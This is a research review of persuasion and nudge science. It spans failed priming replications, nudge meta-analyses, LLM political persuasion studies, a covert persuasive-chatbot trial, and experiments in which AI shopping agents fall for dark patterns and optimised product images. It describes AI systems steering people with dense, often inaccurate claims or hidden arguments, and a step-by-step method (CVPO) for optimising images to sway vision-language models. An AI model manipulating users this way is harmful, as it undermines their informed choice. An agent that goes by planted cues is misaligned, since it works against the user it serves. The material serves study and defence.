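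The theory is hard to refute. Researchers usually identify strong arguments by testing which ones produce favourable thoughts in people who consider them carefully, so those arguments can be expected to persuade careful people. The theory also allows the same property to work by either route. For example, people can rely on a speaker's expertise instead of thinking about the argument, but that expertise can also be a good reason to believe a factual claim.

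### Failed replications of social priming

Social priming is the idea that a brief, unnoticed reminder of a concept changes later behaviour. If this were true, a few stray words could steer people. In a 1996 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students rearrange scrambled sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida". The students then took about a second longer to walk down a corridor than students who had seen neutral words.

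Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 people and infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no difference in walking speed. In a second experiment, people who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to. The experimenters' behaviour may therefore have been the cue that slowed them.

Another well-known study reported that people did 13 percentage points better on general-knowledge questions after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. A 2018 replication by 23 laboratories, with 4,493 participants, found a difference of 0.14 points. These failures do not cast doubt on ordinary priming, in which people recognise the word "nurse" a fraction of a second faster after reading "doctor". That effect is reliable, but it does not show that cues change how people act.

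### How much nudges achieve

A nudge alters people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or materially changing the incentives. Examples include enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out and putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combines 447 effects from 212 publications and reports an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43). If the outcomes follow a bell curve, there is about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen person who received the nudge would do more of the desired behaviour than a randomly chosen person who did not.

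Published studies can exaggerate an effect if journals and researchers favour positive results. In a study with 50 people per group, the effect size d has a standard error of about 0.2, so an estimate has to exceed roughly 0.39 to be statistically significant. If only significant positive results were published, the published estimates from such studies would average more than 0.39 even if the nudge had no effect. Mertens and colleagues found that small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than precise ones, which is a sign of this bias, and they called the bias moderate.

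Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the publication bias severe. They fitted many statistical models of how unfavourable results might go missing and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would reduce the 62% in the comparison above to 51%. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11.

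| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected d, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as simpler labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

In the paper's main analysis, the data were about as likely if nudges had a small average effect as if they had none. The analysis therefore did not show that nudges have no average effect, although the title is easy to misread that way. With the most precise estimates, the data were about three times as likely if there was an effect. For information nudges, however, there was strong evidence against an average effect.

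Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They put more emphasis on the variation, because even if the average is only 0.08, the effects of individual nudges could range from strongly positive to strongly negative, although some of that spread may come from publication bias. They make an exception for defaults, which they accept can have large effects. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the original and corrected averages are both meaningless because they combine incomparable results. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects to replacing one overall number with another, since neither gives the effect of any particular nudge.

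Large government trials avoid much of this problem because researchers can obtain records of every trial, including the failures. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 126 trials that two government-linked "nudge units" ran on 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The 1.4-point figure may still be slightly too high, because the pattern of results suggested that the units had left some unfavourable outcomes out of their reports.

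Later reviews also find small averages. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and training in decision skills, and found an average effect of 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found that messages about what other people do, a typical peripheral cue, had no effect on health behaviour after correction. Defaults are the best-supported kind of nudge, but they may not depend on a cue, because they also work on people who never get round to changing them.

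### An adversary trained on human choices

A nudge's designer relies on a general theory of how people choose. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead searched automatically for ways to steer people. Their method resembles an attack that uses a surrogate network:

1. Record many people doing a task under ordinary conditions.
2. Train a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and results.
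3. Train a second network, the adversary, by trial and error against this simulated person. It controls some part of the task and earns a reward when the simulated person does what the researchers want.
4. Let the trained adversary run the task for new people.

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times, and some choices earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, aiming to make people choose one particular square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply give the target more. People chose the target about 70% of the time, although equal rewards should have produced about 50%.

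The adversary succeeded largely through timing. A person sees a reward only after choosing the square that has it, so the adversary could use up the other square's rewards when the person was likely to pick the target. If it predicted those moments correctly four times out of five, the person would miss 20 of the 25 rewards behind the other square and reasonably conclude that the target gave rewards more often.

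The second task was to press a key when a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared, which raised the number of mistakes by roughly a quarter. In the third task, people repeatedly invested money with a trustee, who received three times the investment and decided how much to return. The adversary played the trustee. One version learned to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two players' earnings equal, and both did better at their goals than a trustee who made random repayments.

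Surprisingly simple models of human choices were enough for Dezfouli and colleagues, who used recurrent networks with ten units for the squares, eight for the shapes and three for the investments. But the tasks were also far simpler than most decisions outside a laboratory. The squares had no meaning, participants could not ask anyone else which one paid better, and the adversary controlled everything they could learn. The experiment is good evidence that optimisation can find weaknesses in how people learn from rewards, but it provides no estimate of how far a similar system could steer someone who is choosing a pension or a politician. People in the first task were also not responding to an irrelevant cue, since past rewards are usually a good guide to future ones.

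### Persuasion by language models

An optimiser can adjust much more in a conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The study measured the effect as the difference in final agreement between people whose model tried to persuade them and people who had no persuasive conversation.

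The researchers compared several ways of making models more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasiveness. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

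One post-training method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models but only about 0.6 points to the effect of leading commercial ones.

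Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their personal experiences, was less effective than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point.

The more persuasive versions generally made more factual claims. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The more persuasive versions were also often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that a system combining the most effective choices would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

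The false claims were probably a by-product and not the source of the persuasion. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, making more inaccurate ones was not associated with greater persuasion. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the British government institute that led the work, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and continue with weaker material. To test the effect of false claims directly, the team told one model to invent information. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was unlikely to detect an advantage to lying.

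### Debaters, donations and petitions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Even after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters remained 4.1 points behind.

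When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Its replies shrank from about 294 words to 55, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Speed and length changed along with the number of claims, so this experiment alone can't show which mattered. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

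Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Changing opinions is also different from changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short conversation with an AI could lead people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Instructing the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best methods for increasing support for a petition but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, but its advantage over other methods was limited to opinions. The AI affected opinions more among people who did not already support the cause, and actions more among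 those who did. Signing may therefore depend more on being prompted to act than on learning something new.

### Explanations for wrong answers

AI systems often explain their answers, and an explanation can make a wrong answer look trustworthy. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an answer and a short explanation from a language model for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based the rating on.

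People based their trust on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. People who relied on their own knowledge distinguished better between the two, with averages of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

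The averages of 4.53 and 4.59 are close partly because of how the researchers grouped the answers. Someone who spots a mistake is likely to credit their own knowledge, so people who noticed nothing remain in the group that relied on the explanation. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, and the study measured trust, not whether people would have acted on the answer.

The explanations varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Citations and statistics raised trust most consistently, and a neutral tone usually worked better than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues also rank combinations of these elements, but the ranking is less reliable. There were 126 possible combinations, so each has only about 49 of the 6,150 ratings of wrong answers. With so many noisy averages, some would be high by chance.

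### A persuasive chatbot in everyday use

Participants in most persuasion experiments have agreed to discuss a particular topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and paid them to use it regularly. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

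The hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift was not distinguishable from zero.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a lack of opportunities. Participants were supposed to have at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page to encourage relevant discussions. Even so, the topic never came up for 40% of the hidden-persuasion group.

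Lack of exposure can't explain the whole gap, though. If the hidden arguments affected only the 60% who encountered them, the average effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. The remaining gap may be partly because the chatbot mentioned the subject only in passing. Timing probably matters too, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the end. The trial covers one issue and one way of hiding persuasion, but it is better evidence about everyday use than any of the laboratory studies.

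### Do dense claims work as reasons or as a cue?

A long list of facts might persuade people because they weigh each fact, or because they take its length as a sign that the speaker is an expert. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. They add a third possibility, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person.

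In their results, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This shows that people did not detect false claims, but not that they relied on the cue instead of thinking about the claims. Someone who hears that a policy halved road deaths, and believes it, has a reason to support the policy whether or not the figure is true.

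Some evidence suggests that people did consider the content. When the AI had to write like a person, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was. In the first petition study, the versions of the AI that people said taught them most also changed their opinions most, with a correlation of 0.87. But being given many facts could make people feel well informed even if they had evaluated very few of them. As with the stockings, people's accounts of what influenced them are weak evidence of what actually did.

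The lasting effects are hard to interpret. According to the two-route theory, opinions formed with little thought should fade faster. AI kept 14% of its effect after several months and the human persuaders kept 5%, which suggests that AI's rapid messages did not persuade people in an especially shallow way. However, the 5% was indistinguishable from zero, and losing 86% of an effect does not suggest deep conviction.

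A better test would adapt Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment. The AI would make either 10 or 30 true claims, and in the 30-claim version the additional 20 would be either strong arguments or accurate but nearly irrelevant facts. If the irrelevant facts persuaded people as well as the strong arguments did, people would be using quantity as a cue. If the irrelevant facts added nothing or weakened the case, people would be weighing what they read. The result might differ between people who care about the issue and people who don't.

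Both processes probably contribute. Using the number of facts as a cue has some basis, because a person who can produce 30 relevant facts in a few minutes has usually studied the subject. A language model can produce them in seconds for either side of almost any question, so the cue is much less valid in a conversation with one.

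## Machine shortcuts and human cues compared

Most studies of nudges and persuasion test only people, so they cannot show whether a machine facing the same choice would be easier or harder to steer. Several recent experiments have given people and AI agents the same choices.

### Nudges in a game of hidden prizes

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight language models a game that Callaway and others had designed to study nudges in people. The player sees a table of baskets and prizes. Each prize is worth a stated number of points, but the number of each prize in each basket is hidden. The player usually loses 2 points for each number revealed. The player then picks a basket and earns the value of its contents. If prize A is worth 20 points and prize B is worth 10, a basket with six As and three Bs is worth 150. Picking a basket at random earns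 about 150 points on average.

| Nudge | What was measured | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One basket is the default | Share choosing it | 0.88 | Six higher (0.94 to 1.00), two about the same |
| A basket is suggested at the start | Share choosing it | 0.37 | All higher (0.62 to 0.99) |
| A new basket is suggested after a choice | Share switching to it | 0.34 | Five higher, one about the same, two lower (0.13 and 0.15) |
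| Information about one prize is cheaper | Share looking there first | 0.81 | Three higher (0.88 to 0.98), most others lower |

The models were usually, but not always, easier to steer than people. When one row of information was cheaper, the clearest difference was that people looked at that row less if its prize was worth little, while the models kept looking there.

Whether the models' hypersensitivity was a mistake depends on the nudge. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so it was usually a good choice. With a default, four models averaged 179.5 points and people averaged 174.9, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The early suggestion was much less helpful, because it pointed to a basket picked at random and revealed only its most plentiful prize. People earned 172 points with it, and the models earned between 137 and 159. GPT-4o had matched people at 171 points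 without a suggestion, so the suggestion lowered its score by at least 12 points.

Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, changed their choices but left them too easily nudged. The size of the gap between models and people is less certain. Cherep and colleagues ran the models with little randomness, so even a slight preference for the default could produce the same choice almost every time, whereas the human figure averages over people who differ.

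### Newer agents on shopping sites

The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones also respond strongly to nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop in a simulated online grocery, choosing between two products in each of six categories. The models picked a preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with reasoning set to high. They picked a product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction 96% of the time with reasoning off and 98% with it set to high. Without a nudge, they picked these products about 50% of the time.

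Halimeh and colleagues copied a 2021 experiment and say that their agents were more responsive than the people in it, but they did not test any people themselves. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) does not make this kind of comparison, because human results from other studies come from different interfaces and tasks. Halimeh's agents also had no tastes of their own and no instructions about what the user liked, and without these, picking the product with the most satisfied customers is a sensible way to choose something like milk.

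Two studies tested people and agents on the same websites. Both used dark patterns, which are designs, such as hidden fees or preselected extras, that trick or pressure users into something they didn't intend. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), dark patterns worked on people 31% of the time and on agents between 60% and 79% of the time. But in *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns and five agents avoided between 62% and 68%.

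People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies, so the disagreement is about the agents. Both studies used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference probably comes from the tasks rather than the models. In *SusBench*, fake claims of popularity promoted extras such as a free trial, which an agent could turn down because the user had not asked for one. Agents avoided them more than 90% of the time. Some tasks in *DECEPTICON* left the goal open, such as buying "the best" air fryer, so a claim about a product's popularity seemed relevant. These claims worked on agents between 60% and 94% of the time, but on people only 18% of the time. Agents may be much easier to mislead than people when a false cue is relevant to the task, and about equally easy when it isn't.

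### Edited pictures of products, houses, hotels and people

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested whether better-looking pictures change the choices of vision-language models. The study took 100 pictures each of products, houses, hotels and computer-generated job candidates, and told an image editor to make each picture more appealing without changing the thing it showed. Nine models then chose between versions, for example when deciding which candidate to hire. A single edit raised the probability that a model would choose a picture by 0.2 to 0.4.

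The researchers then optimised the pictures further. Their most successful method, called CVPO, works as follows:

1. The image editor makes two improved versions of a picture.
2. A model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges them under three different instructions and in both orders. It also explains what would have made the loser better.
3. A language model turns these comments into several new editing instructions, and the editor uses them to make new challengers.
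4. The best challenger faces the previous winner, and the process repeats until the votes are about even or it reaches 30 rounds.

Optimisation often added another 0.1 to 0.3. The edits worked on all nine models, although only one had served as judge.

Of the study's 154 participants, 64 compared original and edited pictures. The table gives the probability of choosing each version of a CVPO picture when it was paired with another version.

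| Version | Average of nine models | Range across models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.29 |
| After one edit | 0.55 | 0.53–0.57 | 0.59 |
| After optimisation | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.66 |

People and models responded to the edits in much the same way, but they differed when Cherep and colleagues compared the final pictures from three optimisation methods. The models chose CVPO's pictures between 54% and 77% of the time, and the weakest method's between 13% and 31%. Another 50 people chose CVPO's pictures 52% of the time and the weakest method's 51%. The human test was too small to detect slight preferences, but large enough to detect a gap the size of the models'. Optimising against a model seems to have produced some changes that people also like and others that mainly affect models' choices.

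The models' preferences may also look stronger than they were, because the researchers discarded any answer that changed when the pictures swapped places. This removed many of the cases where the model was undecided.

### When choosing the edited picture is reasonable

A preference for the edited pictures is not always a weakness. The edits added swimming pools, patios and outdoor kitchens to houses, and marble tables and velvet armchairs to hotels. A buyer may prefer a house with a pool because the pool has real value. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits could make the choice partly rational, and that it is hard to measure how much.

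People were asked to match the original pictures with their final versions, to check that the edits had not replaced the thing pictured. Both raters were wrong on only 11 of 400 pairs. This shows that people could still recognise the house, but not that it was worth the same. If an edit adds a pool that doesn't exist, the picture is a false advertisement, and a sensible buyer could fall for it. Changes in lighting are a better test of whether presentation alone affects the choice, but the main results combine them with added amenities.

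The researchers also tried a defence called image normalisation, in which an image editor evened out task-irrelevant features of the two pictures before a model chose between them. Three rounds of this reduced the advantage of the optimised pictures but did not remove it, and the models' choices depended more often on the order of the pictures. In a test with 40 people, the share choosing the optimised picture fell from 66–83%, depending on the task, to 50–58%. Part of the improvement came from making the original pictures look more like the optimised ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model no longer judges the photographs that the sellers posted.

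### Whether the cue was valid where it was learned

Geirhos and colleagues regard shortcut learning as common to all learners, including animals and people. The rats that smelled the paint support this view. So does the close match between the validity of a cue to a person and the usefulness of a feature to a machine, both of which depend on who chooses the examples.

A learner can also give a valid cue too much weight. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) used 562 picture-message pairs that people had clearly rated as persuasive or unpersuasive. People more often found a picture persuasive if it showed the main object in the message, so the object was a valid cue. But the models relied on it even when it was misleading. Among the pictures that people found unpersuasive, GPT-5's odds of calling one persuasive were about 2.2 times as high if the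 object was present.

The analogy is weaker for other cases. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right were probably not using a cue that had ever indicated quality. A planted shortcut is predictive only because an attacker made it so. Nobody has established where AI agents learned to favour defaults and popular products. They may have learned it from human writing or from later training that rewards them for following suggestions.

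### Whether the change is visible

The faintest adversarial perturbations differ most from human cues in visibility, since people have trouble seeing them. People can easily notice the position of a pair of stockings or the number of facts in a conversation, but they miss how these cues affect their judgement. The nudges and edited pictures that influence AI agents are also visible, so they are more like human cues than like adversarial perturbations.

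The difference may shrink as networks become more robust. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks with a budget of 8/255 on a robust image classifier. When an attack succeeded, the altered picture often looked like the wrong class to people as well. This was the researchers' own impression, not a controlled test, but it agrees with the small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

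### The size of the effect

Veerabadran and colleagues' paired pictures showed that faint perturbations affect networks far more than people. The gap is much smaller for visible changes. In the experiment on edited pictures, the optimised version's advantage over the original was 0.42 for models and 0.37 for people.

Laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect of nudges on both people and machines. In the basket game, the default raised the share of people choosing that basket from 0.51 to 0.88, a far larger shift than nudges usually produce in large government trials. Players had no reason to prefer a particular basket except for its points. An agent with detailed instructions might also be harder to nudge than one that only has to pick a carton of milk.

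### Whether one stimulus works on many minds

Just as some perturbations work on many networks, some edits to pictures appeal to many models and people. Cherep and colleagues summarised the changes that optimisation had made to pictures, such as twilight skies over houses and business suits on candidates, and applied them to new pictures as editing instructions. In three of the four tasks, the edited pictures did better than those produced by an ordinary request to make the picture more appealing. A seller could therefore use the instructions without running the optimisation again.

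Machine shortcuts are easier to exploit when many copies of the same model are in use. The 3,600 agents in the grocery experiment were copies of six models, each with reasoning either off or set to high. A trick that reliably works on one copy should work on most of the others in the same situation, whereas people vary in their tastes and experience. An attacker can also test thousands of versions of a trick on a model that starts afresh each time, while a person would remember the earlier attempts, get tired and perhaps become suspicious.

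### Whether the target can notice and correct the error

More time usually helps people with altered pictures, but they do not always take it. In interviews for *SusBench*, participants said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex and had become more wary of preselected options over the years, yet they avoided those options only 44% of the time. Of the 29 participants, 25 believed that the dark patterns came from the websites and not from the researchers, which suggests that they had learned to expect this kind of design.

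More reasoning has mixed effects on agents. In the grocery experiment, it made Gemini 3.5 Flash choose preselected products 48% of the time, which is about chance, down from 84%. But it made GPT-5.4-mini choose highly rated products 99% of the time, up from 91%. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps an agent override a default but also makes it give more weight to other customers' opinions.

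Cuvin and colleagues found a similar problem with dark patterns. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at greater length, the share of dark patterns that worked on it rose from 38% to 71%. In one test, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it was gone forever. With little reasoning, the agent dismissed this as marketing and chose another fryer. When it reasoned more, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised fryer.

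Larger models also fell for more dark patterns, from 38.5% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL to 73.7% for the largest. But the smallest completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in about half or more of its attempts it neither finished the task nor fell for the dark pattern. It may often have failed before the dark pattern could affect it. The trend is therefore weak evidence that greater ability makes a model more susceptible to dark patterns.

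Describing dark patterns in the agent's instructions reduced the patterns' success by 12% on average, and adding a second model to point them out reduced it by 28.6%. Agents sometimes failed even when they recognised the trick. One agent identified a question about sharing personal data as a deceptive double negative, worked through it, and still gave the answer that allowed the sharing.

### Whether reasons are offered

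Persuasion by argument is the form of human influence that least resembles an adversarial example, even when an optimiser has selected the arguments, because an argument contains claims that a person can evaluate and a perturbation of pixels does not. The person can ask whether a claim is true and whether it supports the conclusion. People may not do this well, as the experiments with inaccurate claims showed, but they could check the claim later or hear it contradicted.

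Nudges fall in between. A satisfaction rating is a reason to choose a product if it is true, but preselecting a product gives no information about it unless whoever set the default had the customer's interests in mind. The reasons a target gives afterwards do not establish what influenced it, as the stocking shoppers showed. An agent's written reasoning can reveal that it noticed a cue, as with the air fryer, but researchers still need to remove the cue and see whether the choice changes.

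### Do people have comparable weaknesses?

Veerabadran and colleagues argue that people and networks share a sensitivity to subtle patterns in natural images. Dujmović and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial, because agreement between people and networks depended heavily on which pictures and answer choices the experimenters used. These positions are largely compatible. Dujmović and colleagues worked mostly with strange synthetic pictures, while the best evidence for shared sensitivity comes from small changes to ordinary photographs. A small effect in the same direction shows that people and networks have something in common, but it is not enough to show that they see alike. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) gradually changed pictures from one interpretation to another and found that people and classifiers drew the boundary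 in systematically different places.

People and models both preferred the edited pictures, but possibly for different reasons. One might respond to the lighting in a hotel room and the other to the furniture. Changing one feature at a time and showing the results to both would help show which features influenced each.

A bigger dispute is whether someone could exploit a weakness specific to one person. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about the paired-picture experiments, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) said he feared video, sound and text generated in real time for his own brain, based on his online history, against which he "wouldn't stand a chance." He presented the experiments as a sign that such precise control might be possible. But they used the same pictures for everyone and shifted choices only slightly, so they are little evidence about material tailored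 to an individual.

Critics of this fear even argue that the experiments count against it. If a perturbation works on people and on networks with different designs, it can't depend on an accident in the wiring of one mind, so it must use something that any good learner would pick up from images. Finding more perturbations that transfer would then strengthen the case for shared features rather than for hidden flaws in individuals.

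This is a good argument about perturbations that transfer, but networks also have weaknesses that other networks don't share. Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network and almost no others. Reznik and colleagues found something similar with generated pictures. Each of their four main classifiers agreed with people no better than chance on pictures aimed at it, but 65% to 72% of the time on pictures aimed at the other three. Testing a network only on pictures made for other networks would have missed many of its errors. Reznik and colleagues cite Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual brains may also have their own weaknesses, which stay hidden because it is so hard to target one observer.

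Nobody has ruled this out, but the practical obstacles are large. One attack on face-swapping software used 40,000 or more queries. A person judging one picture every two seconds would need more than 22 hours to answer that many, and would answer less consistently than software does. Brain recordings could provide more information per picture, but the macaque experiments did not test whether the altered pictures changed what the animals saw. When Wei and colleagues tailored ambiguous digits to individual people, the advantage over general-purpose pictures was small.

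But Sohl-Dickstein's fear does not depend entirely on private flaws. A system that watches how someone responds could get better at using ordinary cues, such as outrage or social approval, without finding anything unusual about that person's brain. Dezfouli and colleagues steered people in this way by controlling when rewards appeared. Critics of the hidden-flaw idea make a related point about cults, which respond to their members, reward obedience and control much of what members see and hear over long periods. That kind of influence depends much more on repeated access to a person than on a precisely designed picture. The eight-week chatbot trial suggests that access alone is not enough, although that chatbot had few chances to bring up its subject.
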